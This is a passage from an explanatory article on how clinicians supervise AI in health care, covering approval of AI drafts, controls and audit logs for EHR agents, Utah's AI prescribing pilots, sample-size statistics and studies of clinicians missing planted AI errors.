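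If she spends an hour of her evening on the drafts, she has 68 minutes for 130 of them, or about 31 seconds each. That is enough to check a simple prescription but not a long note. She would have more time for each draft if she checked orders during the visit, and less if she had to look up laboratory results for each drug.

Clinicians already handle some computer advice quickly. In one large health system, inpatient staff spent about 71 hours a month on 53,106 interruptive alerts, or less than five seconds per alert, according to *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*. A doctor can recognise a familiar warning in that time but has little chance to check whether it is right.

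Official guidance often doesn't address the time clinicians need for review. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, an analysis of guidance on AI scribes, cites a requirement for clinicians to confirm that the captured information is true, accurate and complete. The analysis accepts this as reasonable in principle but points out that the guidance doesn't define the working conditions that would make it possible. If the review is rushed, the clinician is still responsible for a note that the hospital and vendor have encouraged her to treat as routine.

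Legal scholar Nicholson Price also thinks that rushed care leaves little room for careful oversight, especially in hospitals with less money. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), he wants regulators and hospitals to give clinicians clear and limited roles in the short term, supported by training and continued monitoring. For the gabapentin order, the doctor might check the dose and frequency against the kidney result, while the hospital tests how often the scribe gets drug names wrong. In the longer term, Price wants regulators to evaluate medical AI as a tool that can work without constant oversight by a clinician.

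## The case for supervising AI without approving every action

Price sees AI that works without constant oversight as a longer-term prospect, but others want hospitals to start moving toward it now, one task at a time. They agree with the critics that people miss errors when reviewing a long series of mostly good drafts, and they would rather clinicians supervise the AI than approve each action in advance.

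In a 2025 keynote reported by Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, Adam Rodman argued for supervising AI without approving every action. Rodman is a physician who directs AI programs at a centre affiliated with Harvard Medical School. He rejected full autonomy, in which nobody watches the AI. He also said that a hospital has to start with a human in the loop, rather than with supervision alone, and loosen the arrangement as it learns.

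### Why approving the last step may not be enough

The argument is strongest for agents. In *Agentic AI in Healthcare*, Roberts and Kowalczyk (2026) describe an agent as working in a loop, in which it plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts until it finishes the task, hands it to a person or stops.

Suppose an agent handles another patient's request for more gabapentin. It reads his message, looks up his kidney function, checks the dose against a table and drafts the renewal with a note that the dose suits his kidneys. But it has used a two-year-old blood test, and his kidney function has since declined. Every later step follows correctly from the old result, so the doctor sees nothing wrong in the order or the note. To catch the mistake, she would have to open the test results herself, which is the work the agent was supposed to save her.

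Some steps also affect the patient before a clinician has anything to sign. In Roberts and Kowalczyk's example of a colonoscopy referral, an agent could identify the patient, check the required information, contact him, offer appointment times, book one and send the preparation instructions. If a clinician approves only the finished booking, the agent has already contacted the patient.

If the hospital required approval at each of those steps, one referral would need half a dozen clicks from a doctor who is already short of time. Supporters of supervision would instead limit what the agent may do, have software check each step, and have people review a sample of complete cases.

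This makes the doctor's signature weak evidence that the earlier steps were sound. The last approval can still be useful, since a doctor who knows that the patient has been falling might reject the gabapentin without looking at any blood test.

### AI alone and AI with a clinician

Rodman's second argument is that a clinician may add little to a good AI, or even make its answers worse. He said that his two randomised trials, like decades of research in the field, found that giving a person an AI system doesn't necessarily improve that person's performance, and that the AI does better working alone. According to Rodman, the pattern appears in diagnosis, treatment decisions and the reading of breast images and chest X-rays.

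He also cited AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients. In a blinded comparison using people trained to play patients, its diagnoses were at least as accurate as doctors'. The evidence closest to ordinary care came from Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles, where an AI system questions patients, reads their records and suggests treatment for a physician to review. Raters judged 77% of the AI's recommendations optimal, compared with 67% of the physicians' decisions.

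If those results hold for a particular task, requiring approval could do harm. In the hypothetical example of 10,000 drafts, doctors added more errors than they removed when only 20 were wrong.

The Cedars-Sinai study compared the quality of decisions, not patient outcomes. A physician still had to review the AI's suggestions, so the study didn't test what would happen if the AI acted first. The averages also don't show which cases the AI and the doctors each got wrong. If the AI's mistakes were more dangerous, a hospital might reasonably prefer the doctors' decisions despite their lower average score.

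### The harm done by waiting

Approval also takes time, and patients can be harmed while they wait for it. Kayser's *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do* (2026) reports that the average wait for a nonurgent physical with a family doctor in US metropolitan areas was 23.5 days in a 2025 survey, 16% longer than in 2009. IOMC's *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026), a summary of a JAMA article, argues that the shortage of clinicians creates urgent demand for AI that makes care decisions without a clinician reviewing each case.

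Prescription renewals are a better example of harmful delay than physicals, since most people who need a physical can safely wait. A patient can run out of tablets while a renewal request sits in a doctor's inbox. Renewals make up about 80% of all medication activity, according to TechBuzz News (2026), and Utah officials hope that faster renewals will mean fewer missed doses.

Whether speed is worth some extra errors depends on how much harm each outcome does. Suppose that, of 10,000 patients who ask for a renewal, 300 run out of medicine while waiting for a doctor, and 20 receive a renewal they shouldn't have. If an AI acts first, 30 run out and 60 receive a wrong renewal, so there are 270 fewer gaps in treatment and 40 more wrong renewals. Patients as a group are better off unless a wrong renewal does, on average, about seven times as much harm as a gap.

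The AI might easily pass that test for a skin cream or a cholesterol tablet, but it might not for a drug that can damage failing kidneys. One compromise is for the AI to supply a week's tablets immediately and for a doctor to decide about the rest.

### What Epic and others are building

EHR vendors are already building tools for supervising AI without approving every action. At the 2026 HIMSS health technology conference, Epic previewed Agent Factory, a platform for creating and monitoring agents that "reason and act across workflows" (Fierce Healthcare, *Epic expands AI roadmap, previews Factory to build and orchestrate AI agents*, 2026). Health systems can use it to build their own agents without writing code.

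By July, two health systems, Advocate Health and ECU Health, were showing early agents built with it. HLTH's *Epic, Advocate Health and ECU Health Demonstrate Early AI Agent Deployments* (2026) says the agents are meant to automate administrative tasks inside the EHR. Epic's *Newsweek Explores Agentic AI in Healthcare* mentions similar uses for Epic's agents, such as checking in with patients who missed appointments, scheduling lab work and asking patients about their concerns before a visit.

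Some tasks classed as administrative have clinical consequences. An agent that calls a patient about a missed appointment may be told that he stayed at home because he was short of breath. If it books him in for next month, it has made a clinical mistake while doing a scheduling task.

Epic has also begun to let agents work outside its own software. *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps* (Landi, 2026) reported in October that Epic's own assistants and the agents that health systems build in Agent Factory could now look up information and perform tasks in other companies' applications. Epic plans to let outside agents connect to its system too in 2027. *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027* (Deans, 2026) covered an event where discussion centred on which tasks outside software may perform, who controls access and who pays as traffic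 rises.

These connections make it harder to follow what an agent did. If an agent reads a record in Epic, books a scan through another company's software and then updates the chart, the hospital needs both companies' logs to reconstruct a single task.

Epic may also be interested in AI that provides care. *Epic explores AI agents for routine visits* (Diaz, 2026) reported on 20 October that the company was still exploring agents that would help health systems manage care and reduce appointment delays. Such agents would do much more than Art does in Ergo Visit, where a clinician sees the patient and Art drafts the paperwork. An agent that handled a routine visit would choose which questions to ask, so a doctor who reviewed its summary afterwards might never learn what it had failed to ask.

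Amazon's cloud business also announced in November that its Connect Health agents could manage patients' phone calls without staff, including outside office hours. Its health care AI director said that up to 60% of calls to health systems concern routine matters such as bookings and refills. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, a guide for leaders of academic medical centers, notes that some inbox tools can already send replies to patients, depending on how the hospital configures them. It warns that failures in such systems happen faster than a clinician's misreading of a recommendation, are harder to trace and can cause further harm before anyone notices.

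### Controls along the path

Roberts and Kowalczyk offer the most developed account of what could replace approval at each step. They published it in October 2026 on the blog of the EHR Association, the trade group for EHR makers, as the first of five articles written jointly with a committee of HIMSS physicians. Both work for health software companies, so they have an interest in rules that would let agents into hospitals, but they are frank about how unreliable agents are.

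Some proponents of this approach argue that checking an AI's answer made sense when the answer was a draft for someone to evaluate. With an agent, they say, the hospital also has to check whether the agent completed the right workflow, used only permitted actions, followed policy and called for help when it should have. The hospital would have to control which tools the agent can use and which systems it can write to, set conditions for each action, and be able to reconstruct what happened.

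For an agent that renews gabapentin, a hospital might set these controls:

| Control | Example |
|---|---|
| Tools the agent can use | It can read the medication list, laboratory results and the patient's message |
| What it can write | It can renew a prescription at the same dose, but can't raise the dose or start a drug |
| Conditions for acting | The chart holds a kidney result from the past six months, and the dose suits it |
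| When it must hand over | The patient mentions drowsiness, a fall or a new medicine |
| What it must record | The result it used, the date of the test, each action and the software version |

These controls would have stopped the renewal before anything was drafted, because the blood test was two years old. An ordinary program can check the date of a test every time, which a tired doctor at the end of a clinic can't. The controls would not help if the patient had fallen and told nobody, because nothing in his chart or message would trigger a handover. The case for clinician approval relies on this kind of unrecorded knowledge.

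Roberts and Kowalczyk expect much of the supervision to be done through the agent's log. An agent works too fast for people to watch it as they would a colleague, so "the record itself becomes the supervision mechanism". They point out that nearly every certified EHR already has an audit log, which would have to show the agent's whole sequence of steps. They also want hospitals to review the steps even when the result was good, because an agent can reach a good result in a risky way.

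Logging an AI agent's steps is a form of supervision only if someone acts on the log. An agent that handled 1,000 requests a day, with 20 steps each, would add 20,000 entries a day, far more than a person could read. The hospital would need software to look for forbidden or unusual steps and people to read a sample of whole cases.

The two writers favour starting with repetitive work that staff now do across several screens, such as handling referrals and following up overdue tests. Many of these actions can be reversed, and cancelling a booking is easier than undoing the effects of a week on the wrong dose.

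Their own test case is prior authorization, in which an insurer must approve a treatment before paying for it. An agent could gather the documents, check the insurer's criteria, submit the request and follow up if it stalls. But they ask who is responsible if nobody read the submission and a denial arrives a week later, and whether the care team will learn of the denial in time to act.

### The American Medical Association's conditions

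The American Medical Association has mostly argued that physicians must stay in charge. In *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, Owens (2026) reported in August on a framework in which the association insists that doctors remain central to patient care.

The American Medical Association's governance framework of October 2026 sets out terms on which AI agents might do clinical work. According to Vaidya (2026), in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*, the underlying principle is that agents performing clinical functions must have evidence behind them and keep performing well. The framework's four questions cover which tasks an agent may perform, in which situations, and who is accountable. Bruce (2026), in *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence*, connects these questions to liability and licensure.

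The association still supports physician oversight, and Vaidya describes it as doubling down on the physician's central role. But if agents can earn authority through evidence, the disagreement with Rodman is partly about how much evidence is enough and who judges it. The requirement that agents keep performing well also matters, because the model behind an agent may change after the agent passes its tests.

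Some researchers want the government to make that judgment. The JAMA article proposes licensing AI that makes care decisions on its own, much as states license doctors. In a Penn LDI interview, the researcher Bergman called for a federal statute, because under the US Constitution an executive order alone can't override state law. Bergman would accept federal law overriding state rules only if it came with "a real federal standard".

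### Utah's two prescribing pilots

Utah has gone further than these proposals by letting AI prescribe. Its legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in May 2024 to study AI, protect the public and encourage innovation. The office can agree to change how an existing rule applies to one AI product for a limited, supervised period. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that it must work with the agency that regulates the industry concerned to do this.

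In January 2026 the state announced such an agreement with Doctronic, a health technology company. The state's professional licensing division is the third party to it. The agreement, published by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026), lasts 12 months from signing. The office describes these arrangements as temporary relief from rules and says an agreement doesn't mean the state endorses the technology.

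Doctronic's AI asks patients about their condition and decides whether to renew a prescription that a licensed provider has already written. Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* notes that no clinician takes part in real time. The AI can renew prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days for chronic conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. If it finds the renewal appropriate, it sends the prescription straight to the patient's pharmacy, and the patient pays $4.

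In the pilot, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician must review and verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system can prescribe in that class on its own. After that, reviewers check a random sample of about 10%. Counting each class separately is sensible because a good record with blood pressure tablets is little evidence of how well the system will handle diabetes drugs.

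Doctronic told Deseret News (2026) that its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time. For renewals, a high agreement rate can make a system look better than it is. If doctors approve 97% of requests, a program that approved every request would agree with them 97% of the time but miss every patient who should stop the drug. A more useful measure is how often the AI refuses requests that a doctor would refuse.

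On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter strongly recommending that the pilot be suspended, as Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports. The licensing division and the AI office responded to the members' concerns the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). The exchange shows that the state can authorise autonomous prescribing even when most of the board that licenses its doctors objects.

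The second pilot began on 5 October 2026 and lets an AI from Nolla Health issue new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes the pilot's three stages of oversight.

| | Renewal pilot (Doctronic) | Acne pilot (Nolla Health) |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI decides | Whether to renew an existing prescription | Whether to prescribe, and which treatment |
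| Range of drugs | Nearly 200 common medicines | A short list of treatments applied to the skin |
| Approval before the patient gets the drug | First 250 renewals in each drug class | First 100 patients |
| Review afterwards | Random sample of about 10% | Every decision up to the 500th, then a weekly sample |

The acne AI makes a harder decision than the renewal AI because no doctor has examined the patient's skin and chosen a drug. It may mistake another rash for acne. But the renewal AI handles much more dangerous drugs. At worst, a wrong cream usually does less harm than a wrong heart or diabetes drug, and the acne AI's short list of drugs limits what it can get wrong.

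Under the definition Utah drafted in November, the later stages would not count as clinician review, because they rely on samples and after-the-fact checks. The two positions are compatible if the state requires separate authorisation for supervised autonomy, with its own limits, and doesn't let a company describe sampling as approval.

The state has said it will track safety, cost, the effect on clinics' work, how quickly patients get their medicine and whether they take it, and will publish the findings. Without a comparison group, the safety results will be the hardest to interpret, because a patient who does badly after an AI renews a prescription might have done just as badly if a doctor had renewed it.

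### How much a few hundred reviews can show

Both pilots let the AI act more freely after a fixed number of cases. Samples of these sizes are better for detecting a poor system than for showing that a system is very safe.

Let *p* be the share of decisions that are wrong, *d* the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer notices, and *n* the number of decisions reviewed. If errors occur independently, the reviewer's chance of noticing at least one is 1 − (1 − *pd*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If 1% of decisions are wrong and the reviewer notices every error, that chance is 63% after 100 reviews and 99% after 500.

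A record of 500 decisions with no errors is still compatible with a true error rate of about 0.6%. This estimate uses the same shortcut as the audit example, three divided by the number of cases.

Reviewers miss some errors. How many they miss is a separate question, and the table shows the results if they miss a third.

| Decisions reviewed | Chance of noticing an error if 1% are wrong: perfect reviewer | Same, reviewer misses a third | Highest error rate compatible with a clean record: perfect reviewer | Same, reviewer misses a third |
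|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 49% | 3.0% | 4.4% |
| 250 | 92% | 81% | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| 500 | 99% | 96% | 0.6% | 0.9% |

Prior approval ends after 100 acne prescriptions in which reviewers find no errors, but the true error rate could still be 3%, or above 4% with the weaker reviewer. Physicians still review every decision up to the 500th, but only after the patient has the prescription. If 1% are wrong, about four of the next 400 patients will get a wrong prescription before anyone checks it. That may be acceptable for an acne cream, but the same schedule would be reckless for a blood thinner.

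Someone also has to decide what counts as passing. Suppose a state lets an AI continue working alone if reviewers find no more than one error in 250 decisions. An AI with a true error rate of 2% would pass only about 4% of the time, but one with a rate of 0.5% would fail about 36% of the time by chance. If the state allowed more errors, fewer good systems would fail but more poor ones would pass. Reducing both kinds of mistake requires reviewing more cases.

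Once a pilot moves to sampling, the main question is how many patients a fault affects before someone finds it. If reviewers check a random 10% of renewals and catch every error they see, an average of ten wrong renewals will have occurred by the time they catch the first. If they miss a third of the errors they see, the average rises to 15. A busy service reaches that number in days and a small one in months, so a small service should sample a larger share.

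These calculations assume that the AI and its patients stay the same. If the company changes the model after 500 clean decisions, that record describes the old version. The first few hundred patients may also be younger and healthier than those who come later. In a careful pilot, clinicians would go back to reviewing every decision, at least for a while, after any large change to the software or to the people using it.

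### Objections

#### Rare and severe errors

An AI might handle almost every renewal well and still, once in 2,000 cases, renew a drug that could kill the patient. A sample of 500 reviews has only a 22% chance of including such a case. The state would need about 6,000 reviews for a 95% chance of catching one, or 9,000 if reviewers missed a third of these errors, and the pilot might be over by then.

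Supporters of supervision can reply that a doctor who approves every renewal may miss the same rare case, for the reasons critics of approval give. They can also keep the most dangerous drugs off the list, or test the AI on invented cases that contain the dangerous combination. Reviewers would learn more about that error from ten invented patients with failing kidneys than from several hundred ordinary renewals. But someone has to think of the combination before testing for it, while a doctor can notice something odd about a patient without having predicted it.

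#### Agents often fail to finish the job

Roberts and Kowalczyk cite an evaluation of AI agents on long health care workflows, including prior authorization. The agents had all the tools, policies and data they needed, but they completed the whole task only a fraction of the time. They did worse still when they had to do a task several times in a row. Roberts and Kowalczyk think agents have shown that they are capable but not that they are reliable.

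Long tasks are hard partly because small errors accumulate. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and can't correct its mistakes, it completes a 20-step task without an error 82% of the time. At 99.9% per step, that rises to 98%. Similarly, an agent that succeeds on 70% of attempts would succeed five times in a row only 17% of the time, if the attempts were independent.

Some of these failures matter more than others. An agent that gets stuck and asks for help takes up some staff time, while one that submits the wrong diagnosis to an insurer may delay a patient's treatment. A completion score counts both as failures. Before a hospital stops requiring approval, it needs to know how often the agent makes a mistake and carries on.

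Newer models may do better, and some research agents have done much more. Roberts and Kowalczyk describe MIRA, an agent that took histories, ordered and interpreted tests, and planned treatment in a 2026 Nature study. But MIRA worked in a simulated EHR, and the researchers asked for real-world validation and safety review before anyone used such a system in practice.

#### Supervisors may lose the ability to step in

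Rodman worries that keeping a human in the loop can erode clinicians' skills because they come to rely on the AI. Supervision without case-by-case approval could make that worse. A doctor who edits drafts at least sees every case, but one who checks a weekly sample may go months without making the decision herself and then have to make it when the AI fails.

Penn LDI's article on his talk is wrong about the cause of the 2009 Atlantic crash of Air France flight 447. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the crew then mishandled an aircraft they suddenly had to fly by hand. The article blames the pilots for overruling the autopilot and compares them with clinicians who overrule AI. The accident is a better argument against relying on people to take over a task in an emergency when they seldom practise it.

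Hospitals could have doctors handle some cases without AI to keep in practice, and make sure that an agent hands over early enough for someone to read the chart. Both measures would take some of the time that supervision is meant to save. It is also unclear who would be responsible for a decision that no clinician saw. Rodman called liability the biggest obstacle to his plan, because it currently falls on the individual clinician and there is no system for shifting it.

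## Do clinicians catch wrong recommendations?

An earlier example assumed that doctors correct 70% of the wrong drafts they review. In two recent experiments, clinicians corrected the AI's errors only about a third of the time. Other studies report figures that look much better or worse, partly because the researchers counted different things.

### Why average accuracy hides the answer

Studies of medical AI usually compare clinicians' average accuracy with and without it. That average is a poor measure of how clinicians respond to wrong advice, because the AI is right in most cases.

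Suppose doctors at two hospitals work through the same 100 cases. On their own, the doctors at each hospital get 70 right. The AI gets 85 right. After seeing its advice, the doctors at each hospital get 82 right.

| Doctor's first answer | AI's answer | Cases | Right in the end, hospital A | Right in the end, hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 25 | 12 | 20 |
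| Right | Wrong | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 82 | 82 |

The correct adoption rate is how often the doctor switched to the AI's answer when she was first wrong and the AI was right. It was 48% at hospital A and 80% at hospital B. The correct resistance rate is how often she kept her own answer when she was first right and the AI was wrong. It was 100% at hospital A and 20% at hospital B.

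Doctors at hospital A ignore some good advice from the AI but never abandon a correct answer because of it. Doctors at hospital B mostly follow the AI whether it is right or wrong. If a faulty update made the AI wrong more often, hospital B's patients would suffer far more, even though the two hospitals had looked equally safe before.

Neither rate covers the last row, where the doctor and the AI are both wrong and her approval offers no protection. Researchers can't calculate either rate from ordinary EHR data, because the doctor usually sees the AI's draft before she has recorded her own answer. They have to ask for her answer before showing her the draft.

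### An assistant that cites its sources

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, did ask physicians first. They built CORA, an assistant that answers questions using passages it finds in dermatology guidelines and a textbook, and cites those passages. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. Twenty of the physicians had at least ten years' experience after residency.

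For each question, the physicians first chose an answer alone. They then saw CORA's answer with the cited passages, judged whether each passage supported it, and kept or changed their own choice. The researchers did not tell them in advance that some of CORA's answers were wrong.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. Together they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The paper's figures imply this breakdown:

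| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

The correct adoption rate was therefore 64.3% (110 of 171) and the correct resistance rate 64.6% (31 of 48). The physicians didn't follow CORA blindly, or they would have kept almost none of those 48 right answers. Seventeen of the 23 reversals followed wrong advice from CORA. In the other six, the physician seems to have dropped a right answer that CORA agreed with, perhaps by mistake.

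The 64.6% resistance rate overstates how well patients would be protected. CORA was wrong in 92 decisions, and the physicians ended up right in only 31 of them (34%). In 44 of the 92, the physicians had been wrong to begin with, and CORA's wrong answer didn't help them. CORA's own answers were right in about 87.5% of the decisions, so the physicians did worse with CORA than CORA did alone, which is the pattern Rodman described.

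When CORA gave a wrong answer that no cited passage seemed to support, physicians kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%). They did so in only 8 of 23 cases (34.8%) when at least one passage seemed to support the wrong answer. They also adopted CORA's correct answers more often when a citation seemed to support the answer (76.9%) than when none did (34%).

A cited passage can be accurate and on the right subject without showing that the recommendation is correct. If the scribe in the gabapentin case had cited a source for "300 mg three times a day", the source might have given a normal dose for nerve pain in people with healthy kidneys. A doctor who opened it would find the same drug, condition and dose, and might feel that she had checked the order.

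The groups are small, at 25 and 23 decisions, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 17% to 53% for the lower resistance rate and from 79% to 100% for the higher one. These intervals don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers also didn't assign good and bad citations at random. A physician who was already leaning towards CORA's answer may have read its sources more generously, in which case the citation didn't cause her to switch.

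CORA's answers came from Llama-4 Scout, which a hospital can run on its own computers but which is much weaker than the best models available in 2026. With GPT-5, itself no longer a leading model, CORA answered 93% of a larger set of questions correctly. A better model would give physicians fewer wrong answers to catch, but the study can't show whether they would catch a larger or smaller share of them.

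### Nurses and pathologists

In an online pilot, 59 nurses and nine physicians accepted half of the wrong AI recommendations they saw (374 of 748) and rejected 16% of the right ones (112 of 680). Each participant reviewed 21 short invented cases, each with an AI diagnosis and recommendation (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026, *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*).

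Participants trusted the wrong recommendations less, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but still accepted half of them. After each case, the researchers told them whether the AI had been right, and they gained or lost ten points for their decision. Even with this feedback, every wrong recommendation was accepted by some participants.

The researchers made 11 of the 21 recommendations wrong, a higher error rate than any hospital would tolerate. They recruited participants through a paid online panel and did not verify their licences. Most participants were nurses, who don't usually make such diagnoses. Half of the participants had 45 seconds per case, and the researchers counted 50 missing answers as rejections. Excluding those answers raises the acceptance rate for wrong advice only slightly, to 51.7%. Because the researchers didn't record participants' unaided answers, they couldn't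 calculate a correct resistance rate.

The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026) at first appear to have done much better. Twenty-eight of them estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. One type of DNA test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%.

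Across 560 AI-aided estimates, the specialists switched to the AI's side of the cutoff 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of those cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38. The researchers divided 38 by 560 to get an automation bias rate of about 7%.

With the AI's help, the estimates were closer to the true percentage on average. But more estimates moved to the wrong side of the cutoff for relying on the DNA test than moved to the correct side.

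Some of the 38 may have had nothing to do with the AI. A pathologist who estimates 24% one day could easily estimate 27% two weeks later, which would cross the cutoff. The AI was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest, many of which came from collections it had not trained on.

The specialists had a ten-second countdown for half of the images in each round. They abandoned correct answers 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it, but in those cases their estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with it and 19.4 without it. More experienced specialists relied less on the AI. Those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more, so a doctor's confidence in an approved order may be a poor sign that she has checked it.

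### Planted errors in messages and diagnoses

In the experiment closest to an EHR approval step, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore–Washington area reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. They could edit each reply before "sending" it. By design, four of the drafts contained a factual error or a harmful omission. Biro and colleagues published the experiment in 2025, and PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarizes the results.

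On average, the 20 physicians missed two-thirds of the four faulty AI drafts. At least 13 physicians missed each faulty draft, and only one fixed all four. Yet 90% agreed that the AI drafts were trustworthy, and 75% agreed that they were safe to use.

In this simulated inbox study, mentioned earlier, physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without edits. Since they missed the errors in about two-thirds of the faulty drafts, they must also have left errors in many of the drafts they edited. A hospital that treats an edit as proof of careful review would count those replies as successes.

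These physicians had not recorded their own answers and were correcting text, as a doctor does with a drafted order. But the patients were invented. A doctor who knows the patient might notice that a reply mentions a drug the patient has stopped taking, but might also be in more of a hurry than the volunteers were.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of deliberately wrong diagnostic advice, which ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o or conventional sources. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the advice for three of the cases.

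Physicians who received only sound advice scored 84.9% on a measure of diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received flawed advice in three cases. Their leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. These averages include three other cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the gap in correct leading diagnoses was about 29 percentage points in the three cases with flawed advice.

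Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect may have been larger among those who read the errors. The training clearly didn't fully protect physicians from the errors, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the training helped.

The trial also had no group without AI. Physicians who received flawed advice did worse partly because they lacked the good advice the others had, and perhaps partly because the errors misled them. The trial can't separate these two effects, so the full gap can't be attributed to automation bias.

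### Why the figures differ so widely

Much of the difference between 7% and 50% comes from what the researchers divided by. Rosbach and colleagues divided harmful switches by all AI-aided estimates, including those where the AI was right. Choudhury and colleagues divided accepted errors by the number of wrong recommendations. The counts from the CORA experiment show how much this choice matters:

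| Measure | Count in the CORA experiment | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers lost to wrong advice, as a share of all decisions | 17 of 736 | 2.3% |
| Right answers lost to wrong advice, as a share of cases where the physician was first right and CORA wrong | 17 of 48 | 35% |
| Wrong final answers, as a share of all CORA's wrong answers | 61 of 92 | 66% |

All three rows describe the same physicians answering the same questions. A vendor could honestly advertise the 2.3% and a critic the 66%. To estimate how many wrong recommendations will get past its clinicians, a hospital needs the last figure or a similar measure, not the pathologists' 7%.

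The AI's error rate also differed between experiments: about one decision in eight with CORA, four of 18 messages, three of six cases in Pakistan and 11 of 21 in the nurse pilot. Vigilance tends to fall when errors are rare, so clinicians could catch a smaller share of errors in practice than they did in these experiments.

Experience also affects whether clinicians catch wrong recommendations. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% when the suggestion was correct to 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

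Specialists can be much more resistant. Choudhury and colleagues contrast their results with a 2025 study in which 223 dermatologists classified skin images. The dermatologists relied little on AI, and relied on it more when it was right than when it was wrong. Judging an image in their own field may have been easier for them than judging a diagnosis from a short paragraph was for the nurses. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer more to AI when its output is hard to check independently.

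Whether clinicians catch a wrong recommendation may depend as much on the approval screen as on the clinician. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is. Most of these experiments allowed only a few kinds of answer, but in a study of intensive care that Choudhury and colleagues cite, clinicians often accepted one part of the AI's treatment advice and rejected another, or waited.

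In almost all of these experiments, the patients were invented or had already been treated, so wrong answers harmed nobody. But *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease, cites an older study from actual care, in which a machine had wrongly labelled heart tracings as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and in 10% the patient received unnecessary drugs.

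### From an error rate to errors that reach patients

Suppose a health system's AI drafts 10,000 replies to patients in a month, and 2% of them, or 200, contain an error that could cause harm. If doctors catch one-third of these faulty drafts, as in the message experiment, they stop about 67 and send about 133.

If doctors also introduce errors into one correct draft in 500, as in the earlier example, the total is about 153, compared with 80 in that example. Approval still helps, but much less than it did there. On these assumptions, it removes more errors than it adds only if the AI's error rate is above about 0.6%.

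The 2% is a guess. Researchers at Mass General Brigham judged 7% of the draft replies from GPT-4, a much older model, unsafe to send unedited. The next table shows how many faulty drafts would get through at several error rates, leaving out the errors that doctors add.

| Share of drafts with a harmful error | Faulty drafts in 10,000 | Sent if doctors catch a third | Sent if they catch half | Sent if they catch 70% |
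|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 700 | 467 | 350 | 210 |
| 2% | 200 | 133 | 100 | 60 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 33 | 25 | 15 |

If the AI's error rate fell from 2% to 0.5%, only 50 errors in 10,000 drafts would get through even if doctors stopped reading them, compared with 60 when the error rate is 2% and doctors catch 70% of errors. Critics of approval therefore have a good argument for putting effort into testing and design before vigilance, as long as the remaining errors are no more dangerous than the ones eliminated.

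Better review can also use up the time the drafts save. Researchers at Dartmouth College compared AI-generated replies with replies written by doctors, using a portal that held 146,000 conversations. According to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), physicians may spend longer editing AI replies than they would writing their own.

Low catch rates also make schedules like Utah's less reliable, because these let AI act alone after reviewers find no errors in a set number of cases. If reviewers miss two-thirds of errors, they could find none in 100 prescriptions even with a true error rate of almost 9%.

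### Explanations and citations

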